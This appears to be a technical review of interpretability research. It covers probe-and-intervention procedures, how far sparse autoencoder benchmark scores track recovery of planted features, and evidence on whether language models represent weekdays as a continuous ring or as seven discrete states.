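The procedure was tested on sets of three networks with the same architecture, task and training budget. The first network needed a chosen signal to produce its output. The second contained the signal in an equally readable form but didn't use it, so a probe alone could not distinguish it from the first. The third had matched content in place of the signal.

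Cao and Wang repeated this with three random seeds and two kinds of signal, a record of which word fills which role and a geometric link between successive steps of the output. The procedure gave the correct verdict in all three seeds for each condition and each kind of signal. For the geometric link, it also had to find the signal among several candidates without prior information about which one mattered, and it did so in all six networks that contained the signal.

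Random guessing among three verdicts would get all nine right about once in 20,000 attempts, so the procedure clearly works on these networks. Its error rates are still uncertain. At the usual 95% level, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. For each kind of signal, the procedure made no false claims of use on the six networks that didn't use it, which is compatible with a true false-claim rate of up to 39%.

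The procedure also did worse on networks without such carefully engineered signals. To create unused signals in ordinary trained networks, Cao and Wang weakened the connection that carries information about the input to T5's decoder. This left the signal readable but gave the network less access to it. The procedure correctly labelled only one of two such networks for role records and one of three for geometric signals.

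A larger comparison shows why both the probes and the edits need controls. Cao and Wang built 41 cases, so they knew the correct answer to each. The network did not use the signal in 34 of them. Treating every readable signal as used led to 13 false claims. Relying on edits without validity checks led to seven false claims, because an edit can push a network into states it never reaches on its own or change its output through an unintended route. The full procedure led to one false claim and identified all seven signals that the network used, but it withheld judgement on six of the 41 cases.

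A negative result covers only the candidates the procedure searched. In the ordinary T5 networks, Cao and Wang tested 36 possible geometric signals of three types, and none passed. They had built networks with a known signal for only one of these types, the link between output steps. For the other two, nobody has shown that the search would find a signal if one existed.

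## Whether toy results hold in language and vision models

Scores on planted data would be most useful if they predicted which method recovers more of a real network's features. Nobody can test this directly, because recovery in a real network is unknown, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They can use synthetic data to check whether the scores they use for real models track true recovery, look in real activations for failure patterns seen in toy models, or study the few real features whose form is partly known from other work.

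### Which benchmark scores track true quality

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rebuilt three of SAEBench's tests on synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* and ran them on 35 SAEs (five designs, each at seven values of L0).

- **Sparse probing** here uses the $k$ most informative latents, and the concept to detect is a planted feature or a combination of two or three.
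- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to a probe for one class, and checks that probes for related classes still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe on data where two concepts always occur together. It then switches off the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the MCC. It covers the 4,096 most frequent features, which the SAEs had enough latents to learn.

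| Test | $k=1$ or $N=10$ | $k=4$ or $N=100$ | $k=16$ or $N=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means the test ranks the better of two randomly chosen SAEs first about 84% of the time. At 0.48 the figure is 67%, and at −0.64 it is 27%, so SCR with 500 latents would usually rank the worse SAE first.

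Sparse probing did best but had two weaknesses. It tracked F1 much less well (correlations from −0.22 to 0.51), because the classifier sets its own threshold, so it doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. It also stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting of $N = 10$, TPP was uninformative about the MCC. SCR looks acceptable there, but it also ranked a perfect oracle below 11 of the trained SAEs. Its correlation changed with the generator, from 0.90 when feature strengths varied more to −0.10 when features fired more often. The audit treats this change as a further failure of SCR, but the evidence is weak because each correlation rests on five trained SAEs. Five SAEs in random order would reach 0.90 or more about 4% of the time.

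Two other SAEBench tests, automated interpretability and causal editing, need real text or a real language model, so synthetic data can't validate them.

### Checking the synthetic verdicts on Gemma

The audit also followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction improved steadily, but the SCR and TPP scores with $N = 500$ fell, as if training made the SAEs worse. The results on synthetic data had already given good reason to distrust SCR. They were mixed for TPP, whose score with $N = 500$ had a correlation of 0.60 with the MCC but −0.49 with F1, so a researcher who used only the MCC to measure true quality would have trusted it.

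A control from the synthetic experiments had more clearly similar effects in a language model. When the audit shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE and left its encoder alone, the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Neither test uses the decoder, so neither can detect that every latent now has the wrong direction. The causal editing score dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. Together with the high scores of partly random SAEs, this is good evidence that some popular tests can't establish recovery in a language model either.

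These tests are also poor at detecting small improvements. The audit trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. A new design that recovers slightly more planted features might therefore also recover more of a language model's features without showing a clear gain on SAEBench, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence that a toy result doesn't transfer.

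### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for a particular failure from the toy models in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentence templates in which one element varied, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a weekday, and recorded the activations at layer 19. Each set of activations formed a smooth shape when plotted with PCA.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. As in the toy benchmark, they measured how much of each shape a few selected latents could reconstruct. The variance explained levelled off only when the number of selected latents was well above the shape's dimension, which resembles the dilution they found in the toy data.

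The Llama curve does resemble the dilution seen in the toy benchmark, but it could have a different cause. In the benchmark, dilution appeared when the SAE had far more active latents than the shapes required. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure suggested that SAEs for two small language models need an L0 (number of active latents) of about 200. If Llama needs at least as many, an SAE with 64 has too few active latents, not too many. A sharper test would check whether increasing the number of active latents makes the curve level off later, as the toy model predicts.

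The dimension of a shape in a real model is also uncertain. The average positions of the seven weekdays can span six dimensions, even if they form a ring in a two-dimensional plot. On the shape for years, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that fire for years ending in a particular digit and others that carry information about the decade. If Llama stores the digit and the decade separately, an SAE that uses about 20 latents for a century could be describing Llama's representation correctly. The toy benchmark contains no shape built from simpler features in this way, so it can't show how an SAE would treat one.

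Grouping latents by their Ising couplings also worked to some extent on Llama. It recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. Recovering known shapes is a useful check, but nobody yet knows how many shapes the method missed.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A real network allows a stronger test when part of the answer is known. InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and Cammarata and colleagues showed in 2020 that some of its neurons detect curves, each within its own range of orientations. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network and found latents that covered most of the orientations the neurons missed, though each latent still responded to only a limited range. Experimenters can draw a curve at any angle, so they know its orientation exactly, but they don't know how the network should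 represent it.

The toy results suggest that an SAE would tile the orientations and a BSF would keep them together. *Structuring Sparsity* reports both outcomes. A single block of a Grassmannian BSF stayed active at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the drawn curve rotated through 360 degrees.

Fel and colleagues had given the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. To see how it used them, they split its contribution $m(\theta)$ into Fourier modes:

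$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \bigl( A_\omega \cos \omega\theta + B_\omega \sin \omega\theta \bigr) .$$

The vectors $A_\omega$ and $B_\omega$ determine the plane in which mode $\omega$ loops $\omega$ times per turn. The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. The first mode distinguishes all orientations, while the second has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues connect the second mode to earlier reports of curve neurons whose responses repeat after half a turn.

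Any closed curve has a Fourier series, so finding higher modes is not a discovery on its own. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null test, described in their Appendix E. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal total variance, and passed the result through the same block. Over 200 draws, the second and third modes each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real response. The block was active at every orientation, so it acted as a fixed linear map and couldn't have created the modes.

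This rules out noise and the block as explanations, but a smooth set of ordinary detectors would also exceed the same null. If the detectors are evenly spaced and each has a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 degrees, the variance in mode $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2}$ (with $\sigma$ in radians). The second, third and fourth modes then have 0.69, 0.38 and 0.16 times the variance of the first, compared with 0.59, 0.39 and 0.17 in the network's raw response. The higher modes may therefore be another way of describing overlapping curve detectors, with no separate role in the network.

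A 16-dimensional block also has room for several features. In the toy tests, three-dimensional blocks sometimes merged up to three separate lines. A block that merged eight separate curve detectors would stay active at every orientation too. Still, this result is the best evidence that the contrast between SAEs and BSFs carries over to a real network, because the prediction was specific and the experimenters controlled the orientation.

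For most features of a vision model, no such check exists. On DINOv3, a more recent vision model, Fel and colleagues compared methods by how many bits they need to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits identify the active units. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits, while identifying 48 active directions out of 24,576 takes 497, although both give the decoder 48 directions. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. This is consistent with the view that many of DINOv3's features have several dimensions, but a short description doesn't prove that the blocks match the network's features.

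### The case for a weekday circle

The weekday circle is the best-studied shape in language models. Engels and colleagues found it by grouping SAE latents, and they scored each group's two-dimensional projections automatically for signs of an irreducible feature. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the axes. It is near zero if the shape is a combination of two independent features. The mixture index looks for a narrow band around a straight line that contains as many points $f$ as possible:

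$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Bigl( \lvert v \cdot f + c \rvert < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \Bigr), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1 .$$

A high mixture index suggests a mixture of features that don't occur together. The weekday group in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48. Weekdays, months and years were among the groups that looked most irreducible.

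These indices were not designed to distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points. The mixture index would be 0.22 for a full circle with all angles equally likely and 0.29 for seven exact points evenly spaced around it. The separability index would be high for both. Under the formal definition, taken literally, the seven points are a mixture, because a line through any two of them misses the other five, but their mixture index is only slightly higher than the circle's.

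Engels and colleagues also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. They supported this with interventions on the activations, which are stronger evidence than a plot. But moving an activation from one day's position to another's tests only the seven positions, and gives little evidence about the arcs between them. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues also raised doubts about how general the use of the circle is. It found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a model can arrange such a concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

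Engels and colleagues had separate evidence for the arcs. In Mistral 7B, phrases for early times of day moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and phrases for late times moved it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested that interpretation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then checked whether the points on the curve between the averages have meaning in the model.

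They first moved the weekday word's activation in equal steps around the curve at layer 2 and watched the effect on later layers and the output. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between them. They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work suggests that activations from real inputs tend to lie where sensitivity is low. The sensitivity map had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

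The size of this effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves, and the ratio for Mistral 7B was 6.7. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL they were 1.34 along the ring and 1.01 overall, so the spokes hardly appear in that model. Part of the effect comes from the model preparing to output weekday names. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained.

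Other researchers had reported that the output changed smoothly when they steered between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues got the same result when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where an activation translates almost directly into word probabilities. A smooth response there doesn't show that earlier layers use intermediate positions. Their own choice, layer 2, may be too early, because an activation there may reflect little more than which word the model has just read, and words are discrete.

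### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

If the ring represented time continuously, changing the hour should move an activation along it. Gupta and colleagues used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. PCA contributes to this figure because it makes components perpendicular, and the weekday plane was taken from the second and third components. However, days accounted for only about 1% of the variation along the first component, which tracks the hour, so the hour and day directions can't be far from perpendicular.

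The hour shifted activations along the ring in the direction Engels and colleagues reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees. If noon sat at a weekday's average position and midnight halfway to the next weekday's, the shift should reach about 26 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the hour.

A steering experiment gives the strongest evidence. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Llama's activation for the weekday halfway to the next day's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the direction that separates late from early times, with the part along the ring removed, changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day at the weekday word, but outside the ring.

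The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the named days were two or three days apart, the activations stayed close to those days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

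Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web text that ended in a weekday. The raw activations did spread into the gaps, with a typical distance from the weekday's average of 0.65 times the ring's radius. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the context applies to all seven days but would preserve a rotation around the ring. The typical distance fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The midpoint between neighbouring days is about 0.45 from each, so few activations can have reached it.

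Every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so this search would miss intermediate positions that occur at other words. A phrase like "the small hours after the party" might be more likely to produce one. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they take only seven values. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven states arranged in a circle. This evidence doesn't undermine the circular order, which word statistics can produce without any continuous variable.

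### A planted test for continuity

Tests with planted circles could not have settled this dispute. Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark contains only continuous shapes, so it doesn't test whether a method mistakes separate points for a ring. Two planted datasets could test this. Both would place a feature at an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1 and add the same other features and noise. In one, $\theta$ would be uniform over the full circle. In the other, it would take one of seven evenly spaced values, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

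The pair is a demanding test because the averages of $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ are zero in both datasets for every $k$ from 1 to 6. The two features therefore have the same mean, the same covariance and the same higher moments up to the sixth. PCA gives the same components for both, and a block that spans the plane reconstructs both equally well. The first difference appears at $k = 7$, which suggests a simple score for the angles $\hat\theta_j$ that a method recovers from $n$ samples:

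$$C = \Bigl\lvert \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{7 i \hat\theta_j} \Bigr\rvert .$$

With perfect recovery, $C$ is about 0.83 for the clusters and about 0.03 for the full circle with 1,000 samples. A method passes only if it gets both right.

Some common procedures would fail on one of the two datasets. Fitting a smooth curve through seven averages produces a ring from either dataset, so the clusters would wrongly appear continuous. An SAE that uses one of seven latents at a time would fail on the full circle. It moves every point to the nearest latent's direction, so $C$ would be 1 and a researcher would see seven clusters. The error would be hard to detect from explained variance, which would be 93.5% for the full circle and about 99% for the clusters. An SAE with overlapping tiles, or a BSF with one good block, could pass on both datasets.

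Activations alone can't always show whether a feature is continuous. If 95% of the samples from a truly continuous feature fell at seven angles, $C$ would be close to 1 even with perfect recovery. To find out whether a network uses the positions in between, an experimenter would also need to train a pair of small networks. Both could receive a day and an hour and pass them through a two-dimensional bottleneck. One would have to output only the following day, and the other the day and hour 30 hours later. The experimenter could plot the bottleneck activations for all 168 hours of the week to see how each network arranged them, and then run the sensitivity test of Gupta and colleagues. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that real inputs produce. If seven sensitivity minima appeared in a network with seven clusters but not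 in one with a full ring, their main measurement on Llama would be much easier to interpret.
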